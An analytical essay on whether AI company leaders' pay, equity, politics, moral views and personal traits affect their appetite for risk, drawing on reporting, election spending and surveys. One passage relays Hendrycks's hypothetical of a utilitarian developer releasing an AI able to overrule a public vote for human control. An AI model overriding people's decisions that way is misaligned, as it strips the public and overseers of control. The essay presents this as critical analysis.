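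The bankers stood to lose if they were wrong, and that didn't make them see the danger. This is a reason to be less reassured by the thought that AI leaders would die in a catastrophe too.

Amodei's warnings show that pay hasn't made every AI leader deny the danger. But pay could still bias other beliefs, such as the belief that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would carry on. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the writer Jasmine Sun described interviewing researchers at frontier companies. Many thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, and some added that they might as well secure part of the proceeds. This belief is convenient for anyone who owns shares, though it may still be true.

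Noahpinion's *AI Techies!*, an essay about young AI workers in San Francisco, argues that the scene's shared ideas, including worries about malign AI, give people a sense of purpose whether or not the ideas are true. Timing is another reason not to attribute everything to money. Anthropic's founders decided to build powerful AI years before it made them billionaires, so their fortunes can't have caused the original decision, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

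### Employees with something to lose

Employees could restrain a reckless leader, but many also own shares. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion worth of shares from current and former staff in 2026. Staff had sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion worth in 2024.

These sales could make employees more independent, because those who have already sold can afford to resign or complain. But employees who are waiting to sell have a reason to keep the company's value high, which could make them less independent. Anthropic's employees seem to have preferred to wait. According to the same report, they sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing.

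Many still cannot sell, because their lock-up can last up to 180 days. The sums are large even for people far below the founders. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme that adds one or three shares for each share they pledge to charity. TechCrunch estimated the pledged shares at $23 billion, which would average more than $8 million per participant if about half of the company's 5,300 employees have joined.

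Sun thinks fear drives some people to these companies more than greed does. Many workers she knows believe that once AI can do most jobs, only people who own part of a frontier company will have any economic power. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's group of doctoral students had left early for jobs at AI companies. This evidence is second-hand, and Sun adds that most people don't literally believe in a "permanent underclass". Mironov notes that the idea is contested, since a worker's savings might be too small to help and property rights might not survive such an upheaval.

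For someone who does believe it, money matters a great deal. In the utility formula, halving a person's consumption lowers the value of a year from 5 to 4. To avoid that, they should accept up to a 20% chance of death, which is more than an ordinary person would accept for limitless riches. A junior researcher who fears poverty could therefore have a stronger financial motive to gamble than the billionaire in charge. Each researcher may also see joining the company as nearly free of risk, because one person barely affects the total danger.

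Even former employees used to risk losing money if they criticized OpenAI. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) that the company asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to disparage it. If they refused, its documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity or exclude them from future share sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, believing he would lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, said he gave up close to $1 million by also refusing to sign. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause, though Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI then dropped the terms and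 released former employees from their promises.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner show that some people will risk a fortune to speak freely. Nobody knows how many others signed and kept quiet, and those who signed had the most direct knowledge of how carefully the company was working.

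## Political convictions and political spending

Political convictions could make an AI leader more or less careful inside the company, and could also lead them to support or fight government rules for every company. The evidence that an executive's party affects caution is modest and comes from other industries. Efforts to influence the rules are easier to see, because people at frontier AI companies and the companies' investors spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Some spent money to stop state AI laws and others to get stricter ones, although the two groups were about equally rich.

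### What technology founders believe

Technology founders tend to want high taxes on the rich and few rules for business. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, found this in a February 2017 survey. They contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. The 691 who answered (16%) were mostly millionaires, and a typical one ran a company of about 100 people. The researchers put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

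About 75% of the founders supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% supported Donald Trump. About 83% favored higher taxes on people making more than $1 million a year, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But they resembled Republican donors on regulation. About 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

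The survey also asked people which of four approaches came closest to their own view:

| Preferred approach | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Regulate lightly and redistribute | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
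| Regulate lightly, don't redistribute | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The millionaires in the last column split almost evenly among three of the approaches, so being rich doesn't seem to produce the founders' combination of views.

Several comparisons suggest that much of the founders' dislike of regulation is sincere, rather than a way to protect their own businesses, though Broockman told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he was sure self-interest explained some of their views. In the survey, half the founders were asked whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and about 93% approved. The other half were asked whether florists could fairly raise their prices on holidays, and 96% approved, though most of the public thought this was unfair. The founders were also more hostile than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, in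 which few founders had a stake. Computer science students at Stanford were already less supportive of regulation than biology students there.

A founder can dislike regulation without liking danger, perhaps because they think engineers handle danger better than officials do. The survey asked about taxis, drones and firing workers, and someone who opposes strict rules for taxis could still want them for explosives. The survey also took place before most founders had any reason to think about regulating frontier AI.

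An early fight over AI regulation did not follow party lines. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it the same summer he endorsed Trump, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

### Party and company caution

Outside AI, companies run by Republicans seem to be slightly more careful with money. In *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers* (2014), Irena Hutton, Danling Jiang and Alok Kumar inferred managers' politics from their campaign donations. Companies with Republican managers had less debt, spent less on equipment and research, and made safer investments. They were also more profitable.

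Cautious companies may simply hire Republican managers, so Hutton and colleagues looked at shocks the companies had not chosen. After the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, Republican managers cut back on risky investment. When a company changed its chief executive, including after the previous one died, its borrowing moved in the direction the new leader's politics would predict. But even after a death the board chooses the replacement, so the choice may still reflect the company's existing attitude to risk.

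Dane Christensen, Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues later found a similar pattern in taxes. In *Top Management Conservatism and Corporate Risk Strategies* (2015), they reported that companies with Republican-leaning executives avoided less tax than those with Democratic-leaning executives. This is a little surprising, since Republicans usually want lower taxes, but it makes more sense if aggressive tax avoidance is a gamble on not being caught.

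In *Political Values, Culture, and Corporate Litigation* (2015), Hutton, Jiang and Kumar found that companies with a Republican culture faced more lawsuits over civil rights, labor and the environment, while those with a Democratic culture faced more over securities fraud and intellectual property. Executives of each party seem to have been more careful about the harms that their own party takes seriously.

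It isn't clear which of these categories AI catastrophe belongs in. If it resembles pollution, the lawsuits suggest that Democrats would be more careful, while the research on debt and investment suggests that Republicans would be. I don't put much weight on either prediction. Musk has said that he voted for Democrats in presidential elections until 2020, so he was voting for Democrats when he bet most of his first fortune on rockets and electric cars. He apparently kept his appetite for big bets after he changed parties.

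### Utilitarians and the survival of humanity

AI leaders' moral philosophy might matter more than their party. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who or what experiences it.

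Hendrycks's argument starts from the possibility that AIs could become sentient. If they did, they might be able to turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than people can, and they might vastly outnumber people. A total utilitarian should then want most resources to go to AIs. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of resources and AIs get the rest. He thinks a utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a nearly ideal future for AIs would choose the AIs. If the public voted to keep humans in charge permanently, for instance, a utilitarian developer might see the vote as a terrible waste and release an AI that could overrule it.

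Suppose a future under human control is worth 1, a future full of flourishing AIs is worth 1,000, and a future with nobody in it is worth 0. A total utilitarian would then give up a guaranteed human future for any gamble with more than a 0.1% chance of producing the flourishing AIs, even if all humans would die whether it succeeded or failed.

Hendrycks offers two kinds of evidence that such people have influence. The first is an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The second is a set of personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations,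 shared a house with Dario Amodei in 2016. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

This evidence is thin. Critch's figures are one person's estimates about AI professionals in general, not about the leaders who make the decisions. Sharing a house with an effective altruist doesn't make somebody a total utilitarian, and many effective altruists aren't utilitarians. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

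The best reply is that the same arithmetic weighs heavily against recklessness. An AI with arbitrary goals would have no particular reason to make itself or anyone else happy, so even someone who wanted AIs to inherit the universe would first have to learn how to control what they value. In the example above, another year of safety research that raised the chance of a flourishing future from 50% to 51% would be worth 10, or ten times as much as the entire future under human control. Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He reached his results favoring less delay for superintelligence by leaving out future generations.

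People concerned about future generations have funded much of the work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, gave Hendrycks's own Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. So utilitarian beliefs have probably made AI companies more careful so far. Hendrycks's worry applies more to a later decision, when a developer might be confident that an AI would flourish but not that it would leave room for people. Decisions about how long to test a model, or how well to guard it from thieves, don't force anyone to choose between humans and happy AIs.

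Some people welcome a successor to humanity without being utilitarians. Hendrycks repeats a report that Larry Page, one of Google's two controlling founders, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" and argued about it with Musk. Musk has said that the disagreement helped persuade him to co-found OpenAI. The two men are within two years of the same age and both were already billionaires, so neither age nor wealth explains why they disagreed. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He also listed money and the belief that somebody else would build it anyway as motives.

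### Who paid for what in 2026

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

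| Donor | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz, investor | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First's nonprofit arm |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First |
| Elon Musk | $486 million | Republican candidates and groups |

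*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, is the source of the figures for the Brockmans and Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports both Amodei's gift and Anthropic's ban on the nonprofit using the company's money for elections. That ban probably matters less than it seems to, because a group that gets $40 million for its other work can raise money for elections from somebody else.

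Leading the Future started first, in August 2025. By the following April it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models.

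Both networks spent more on the Bores race than on any other that year. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, and Leading the Future's spending may have helped keep an advocate of regulation out of Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't oppose regulation.

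After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats where its candidates were almost certain to win. Gage reports that it entered three competitive races, including a Senate race in South Carolina, and its candidates lost all three. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Those results mainly reflect a very good year for Democrats, who flipped more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. The candidates the industry backed in close races were mostly Republicans, who would probably have struggled even without AI money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results, even though they belong to an organisation that wants more regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and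 AI lost the midterms*, points out that the industry's groups could still claim many victories because they had backed so many safe candidates. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Groups that want tighter rules also outspent their opponents. Gage counts $44.4 million from these groups and $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies. Some of the groups favoring regulation are funded partly by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so the $44.4 million didn't all come from Anthropic's circle, but the AI industry is still divided over regulation.

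Meta ran its own groups, which focused on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to the AI industry. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by 22 June. Much of the rest may have come later, or may appear only in state records, which are harder to search than federal ones. State elections are a sensible target for a company worried about AI laws, because states have passed most of the AI laws in the US.

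Musk spent about six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined. He gave super PACs a record $486 million, nearly $200 million more than in 2024 (Political Wire, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*, 2026). More than $200 million of it went into a Senate race in Texas, where his candidate lost (Mesa, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said he would do "a lot less" political spending.

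Musk has political interests unrelated to AI, and his companies depend on the government for rocket contracts and approval of self-driving cars, so his donations shouldn't be treated as spending on AI policy. But someone who donates that much can get a hearing on any subject. In *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg, 2026), an expert on political spending says that this kind of money helps set the agenda even when the candidates lose.

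Donations are also a poor guide to what donors believe. In 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Hutton and colleagues inferred ideology from donations, and their method would classify the Brockmans as strongly Republican. But the couple could just as easily have given because they liked the administration's AI policy, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with a president who could help or hurt OpenAI.

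### Similar fortunes, opposite policies

Brockman and Amodei are close in age, at 39 and 43. They worked together at OpenAI until Amodei left in 2020, and each now has a fortune of more than $20 billion, nearly all of it in the frontier AI company he helps lead. Yet Brockman helped fund a campaign against state AI laws, while Amodei gave money to the campaign's main opponent. Their wealth made the larger gifts possible, but it can't explain why the two men supported opposing sides.

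Two people are a tiny sample, and they also work for different companies. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so it might lose less than its competitors from strict rules, or even gain if the rules kept smaller rivals out. Brockman's donations could similarly benefit OpenAI. Each man might also sincerely believe what suits his employer.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that AI leaders warn about the technology for commercial reasons. He points out that these leaders were worried before they ran AI companies, and that many had spoken up before joining the industry. This is a strong reason to think their warnings are sincere, but a weaker reason to trust the laws they support, because a person can fear a catastrophe and still prefer the version of a safety law that hurts their company least.

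Employees' donations are also hard to explain by company interest. Gage lists staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First. The OpenAI staff were funding the side that their company's president was spending money to defeat. They might own OpenAI shares too, so conviction seems the likelier explanation for their donations, although nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed.

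### When donors remove an outside limit

A donor's motive matters much less to everyone else than what the money achieves. For example, a law might require 60 days of safety testing before a company releases a powerful model. Without the law, one company would still test for 90 days, but a competitor would test for only 14. If the president of the careful company pays for a campaign that defeats the law, the competitor will test for 14 days instead of 60. The public faces the same extra danger whether the donor loves risk or is unusually cautious and dislikes bureaucracy.

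Leading the Future's supporters oppose state AI laws because they believe that regulation protects big companies from new competitors and helps China, and that one national law would be better than fifty different state laws. A rule that slowed American companies could increase the total danger if it let a less careful Chinese company build the most powerful AI. But this argument supports replacing state laws with a national law that limits risk. If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, the careless company in the example could go back to 14 days.

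Election results probably understate what this spending can do. Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies in 2024, which built a large reserve and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may drop a bill, and election results wouldn't show that decision. Leading the Future also finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. But its opponents have learned that voters dislike AI money. The Democrat who won in South Carolina, for example, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". A candidate might now welcome an attack from the industry.

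A company's caution can also cost it money if it provokes political opposition. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety could bring political backlash, a risk that Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Companies list every plausible threat to their business in documents for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic would sacrifice much for its principles. But if a government withholds contracts from a company because of its safety policies, the company's leaders have a reason to weaken those policies even if their views about AI haven't changed.

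## What surveys show about personal traits and views of AI risk

In surveys, men and people who say they like taking risks tend to be more positive about AI, while age and income make little difference. The respondents include thousands of AI researchers and ordinary Americans but almost nobody who runs an AI company, so the results are only weak evidence of how a leader's age or wealth might matter.

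### AI researchers and extinction

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace's team emailed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses. Each person saw only some of the questions, so 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the average was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers.

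Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. If company money made people play down the danger, the industry figure should have been lower. But "industry" covers every kind of company, and most of the researchers there probably did not work on frontier models. Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic about an "extremely good" outcome, giving it a median of 12.75%, compared with 10% in academia.

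People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about AI may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. They also report a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot putting more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. But elsewhere they report that the same group's median answer to that question was 5%. Both figures can't be right, so the smaller gap in extinction estimates is safer to use.

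Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10% chance of AI causing extinction, twice the figure for Europe and North America. The question's wording made as much difference. The median was 10% instead of 5% when the question asked about humans failing to control advanced AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction.

Grace and colleagues did not break down the extinction answers by age. Their closest comparison was by years in the field, which had no significant effect on when respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task. Those forecasts don't measure concern about risk, because someone can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to be dangerous.

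The survey is three years old, although *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses it as the benchmark for human researchers. AI has improved a lot since then, so the same people might answer differently today. But the median extinction estimate was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' forecasts for human-level AI came forward by 13 years between the two surveys.

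A low response rate can bias the results if worried people are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues described the topic only vaguely in their invitations and found no sign of a large bias. Results can be very different without such precautions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending a Harvard event about extinction risk from AI, and their average answer was about 50% before the event started. The wording and the date also differed, but people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not typical.

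### Differences within groups

An earlier survey of people who study how computers process language, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), compared respondents by more of their personal traits. About 6,300 researchers had published enough to qualify, and 327 (5%) took part. Of those who gave an opinion, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority.

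Even so, Michael and colleagues found more variation within demographic groups than between them. The strongest correlation of any trait with any answer was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private companies have too much influence over the field. Working in industry thus accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in that answer. The correlation between belonging to a minority and thinking a catastrophe plausible was 0.19, or about 4% of the variation. None of the ten strongest correlations was between employer and views on catastrophe.

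Researchers' opinions of today's language models predicted their views on the future of AI better than their sex or employer did. Those who believed that language models could understand language were more likely to think recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence, with a correlation of 0.42.

### Left-wing researchers who are wary of regulation

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which also gives the ages of AI researchers, let researchers and 825 members of the public place themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). It ran in May 2024, and 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. The members of the public came from an online panel, matched to the American population by age, sex, ethnicity and party.

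The policy questions were about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can feel or perceive things from their own point of view. People might answer differently about dangerous AI without such experience.

| | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the midpoint | 70% | 44% |
| At the midpoint | 14% | 18% |
| Right of the midpoint | 16% | 37% |
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
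| Governments should regulate now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% | 41% |

Among the public, people further to the right were less likely to want regulation now. The researchers leaned further left than the public but wanted less regulation, so something about being an AI researcher seems to outweigh political leaning. Researchers may know more about the technology, or they may dislike rules that would apply to their own work. The technology founders who voted for Democrats but opposed regulation are a similar case. The comparison between researchers and the public is rough because more than half of the researchers lived outside North America, and "left" means different things in different countries.

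Dreksler and colleagues also tested whether age predicted people's answers. They report that views on governance were correlated with gender, religiosity, politics and use of AI tools, but don't mention age. The gender result is hard to interpret because female researchers were more likely than male ones to support regulating now, but also more likely to support never regulating. Only 52 respondents said they were women, so at least one of these results may be due to chance.

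### Risk-taking and support for AI among the public

The most direct evidence on willingness to take risks comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Jones has surveyed 11 American adults every day since April 2024, and had 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. Respondents come from Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for money, so there is no response rate in the usual sense. They say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. They also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, using the same question that Dohmen and colleagues used in Germany.

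Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI. Someone who answered 8 would be about 0.8 points more supportive than someone who answered 4, which is a little less than the step from "somewhat agree" to "agree". Jones's margin of error implies that willingness to take risks accounts for about 8% of the variation in support, which is a lot for a single question about personality. Even the people least willing to take risks were roughly neutral about AI on average.

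Support also differed by gender, averaging 1.34 among men and 0.67 among women. That gap is as large as the one between people more than three points apart on the risk question. Men tend to be more willing to take risks, so the two results probably overlap.

Age had almost no effect on support, which rose by 0.04 points per decade. Age accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation. At that rate, the twelve-year gap between AI leaders and other chief executives would correspond to a difference of 0.05 points.

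Younger people supported AI slightly less in Jones's survey, contrary to the argument about youth. That argument predicts more support because younger people are more willing to take risks, and people who are willing to take risks support AI more. If willingness to take risks declines with age at the rate Dohmen and colleagues found, and a standard deviation is about 2.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale, someone ten years younger should give AI about 0.12 points more support. Something else about younger people must more than cancel out the effect of their greater willingness to take risks.

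The age gap in support seems to be recent. Support fell overall during the two years, and it fell faster among the young. If the change was steady, younger people were slightly more supportive than older people in April 2024, but by May 2026 each extra decade of age was associated with about 0.14 points more support. People's willingness to take risks doesn't fall that quickly, so the young have probably changed their minds about AI itself, perhaps because they worry about jobs.

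Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Jones suggests that people may be happier with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power.

### Gender, income and education

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. These people also belonged to a commercial survey panel, which the researchers matched to the census. The survey measured four attitudes on seven-point scales:

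- concern about eight possible uses or effects of AI, such as fake photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, and robots that become conscious
- support for developing AI further
- whether its benefits outweigh its risks
- whether its effects on jobs, healthcare, safety, education and quality of life will be good or bad

Gender was the only demographic trait that predicted all four views of AI after adjusting for the other traits. Women were 0.27 points more concerned than men and 0.36 points less supportive of further AI development. They were also more likely to think that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and that its effects would be bad.

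People with higher incomes were slightly more concerned about AI, by 0.04 points for each step up the income scale, but income had no clear relationship with the other three attitudes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth made people relaxed about AI. However, the typical respondent had an income of $40,000 to $49,000, so the result is weak evidence about billionaires. Better-educated people were more positive on three of the four measures. Party made no clear difference, which is consistent with Jones's finding that the parties' views diverged only later that year.

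The published results give no figure for age, but Palm and colleagues cite a 2018 national survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which found that older Americans were less supportive of developing AI. Jones's more recent finding suggests the opposite, though the samples differ.

General attitudes to technology predicted support for AI better than income did. Each extra point of agreement that Silicon Valley should have the freedom to innovate went with 0.38 points more support for AI. The two measures overlap a little, since AI is the main thing Silicon Valley is now building.

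### Why leaders could be different

Surveys rarely reach people at frontier companies, let alone their leaders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 9 worked at a frontier company. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues included only five industry researchers who described their job as managerial and two members of the public with an income of $500,000 or more.

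Leaders may also be too similar to one another for these results to explain differences between them. If nearly everyone who founds an AI company would answer 8 or 9 on Jones's risk question, willingness to take risks could help explain why they became founders, but it would explain little about why one of them tests models for longer than another.

People's stated views are also a poor guide to their decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Dario Amodei has given a similar estimate for a civilisational catastrophe. Yet that year Bengio signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, while Amodei was running a company that trained them.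 The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 38% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% said slower progress would, and the rest preferred the current pace.

People who take more risks may support AI more because they see the same dangers as everyone else but mind them less, or because they expect AI to do more good. Jones did not ask what people expected from AI, so the survey can't separate these explanations. Other surveys suggest that expected benefits matter. Among the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Michael and colleagues found that 23% of language researchers expected their field to do good overall but considered a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

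*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to identify the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed more about what would happen and what would cause it than about values. The optimist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is 19 years older than the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

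This supports the idea that beliefs matter more than a taste for risk, but a podcast is a poor place to detect selfish motives, because a guest willing to risk other people's lives for personal gain would be unlikely to say so.

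## How much one leader can shape a company

A leader's taste for risk affects other people only if it changes what the company does. Evidence from other industries suggests that company policy varies with who is in charge, though partly because boards pick leaders who will carry out a policy the board already wants. Founders with voting control have much more freedom than ordinary chief executives, but they still depend on scarce researchers. A race against careless rivals can also lead a cautious leader to make almost the same choices as a reckless one.

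### Do companies resemble their leaders?

In 1984 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that organisations reflect their top managers, an idea now called upper echelons theory. *Managerial Style*, a later paper, quotes a book in which Hambrick and two colleagues describe executives as facing far more information than they can comprehend, much of it ambiguous or contradictory. In their theory, executives therefore notice some things, miss others and interpret what they notice according to their own experience and values.

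Values are hard to measure, so Hambrick and Mason suggested studying traits that are easier to observe, including age, education, career background and financial position. They predicted that companies with younger managers would pursue riskier strategies. The popular argument about young, rich AI leaders is a version of this theory. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later added that leaders matter more when they have more discretion, so the head of a tightly regulated water company should have less influence than the head of a start-up.

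Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, give a reason to expect individual leaders to have large effects on AI companies. In their model, managers in complex environments direct their limited attention in a way that magnifies small differences in expertise, so similar managers can end up running very different companies. In simpler environments, the differences shrink. Building frontier AI is highly complex. But expertise is the trait that matters in this model, so Dario Amodei's scientific training and Sam Altman's background in start-up investing would matter more than Amodei being two years older.

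### Following managers between companies

A company that borrows little under a cautious leader might have borrowed little under any leader. To separate the leader's effect from the company's, Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. If each company borrowed more than usual while the same manager was there, the manager may be the reason.

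They tested this on about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999, with an equation of the form

y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε

where y is a company policy in a given year, such as its spending on research. The term α captures what was happening to all companies that year, γ captures what is permanently different about the company, and X its current circumstances, such as its size and profits. The manager's personal effect is λ, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. Bertrand and Schoar then measured how much more of the variation in each policy the equation explained once it included λ.

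| Policy | Explained without managers | After adding chief executives | After adding all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of takeovers | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |

On average, managers added a little more than four percentage points to the variation explained. That is a modest share of the total, though it can be a large part of what the company's own history leaves unexplained. Chief executives alone added only one point for research spending and nothing for debt. For takeovers, chief operating officers and division heads accounted for most of the added explanation. If AI companies are similar, people such as Koray Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang at Meta could matter more than their rank suggests.

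Selection could also explain these differences, so Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that managers caused them. Their method also cannot separate a manager's effect from the company's if the manager never changes companies. Mark Zuckerberg has run only Meta, so the method cannot show what Meta would be like without him. Elon Musk is a better subject because he runs several companies, but he founded or took over each of them early and may have picked businesses that suited him.

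### Departures that the company did not choose

If leaders impose their personal styles, a company should change course as much after its chief executive dies as after it dismisses one, because the successor is a different person either way. But Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, in a study whose early version was titled *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), found unusually large changes only after departures that were not forced on the company from outside. Those changes were larger where the company probably had more candidates to choose from, which makes it easier to find someone who fits the board's plans.

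A leader chosen in this way may still be essential to the change, but the leader's traits would partly reflect what the board wanted. Replacing that leader with someone of a different age or level of wealth from the same shortlist might make very little difference.

This applies best to hired managers such as Sundar Pichai. Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang Wenfeng started the companies they lead rather than being chosen by a board. Founders choose the early staff and often the directors too, so the company is more likely to fit the founder than the other way round. Founders are still selected, but investors do much of the selecting when they decide whom to fund.

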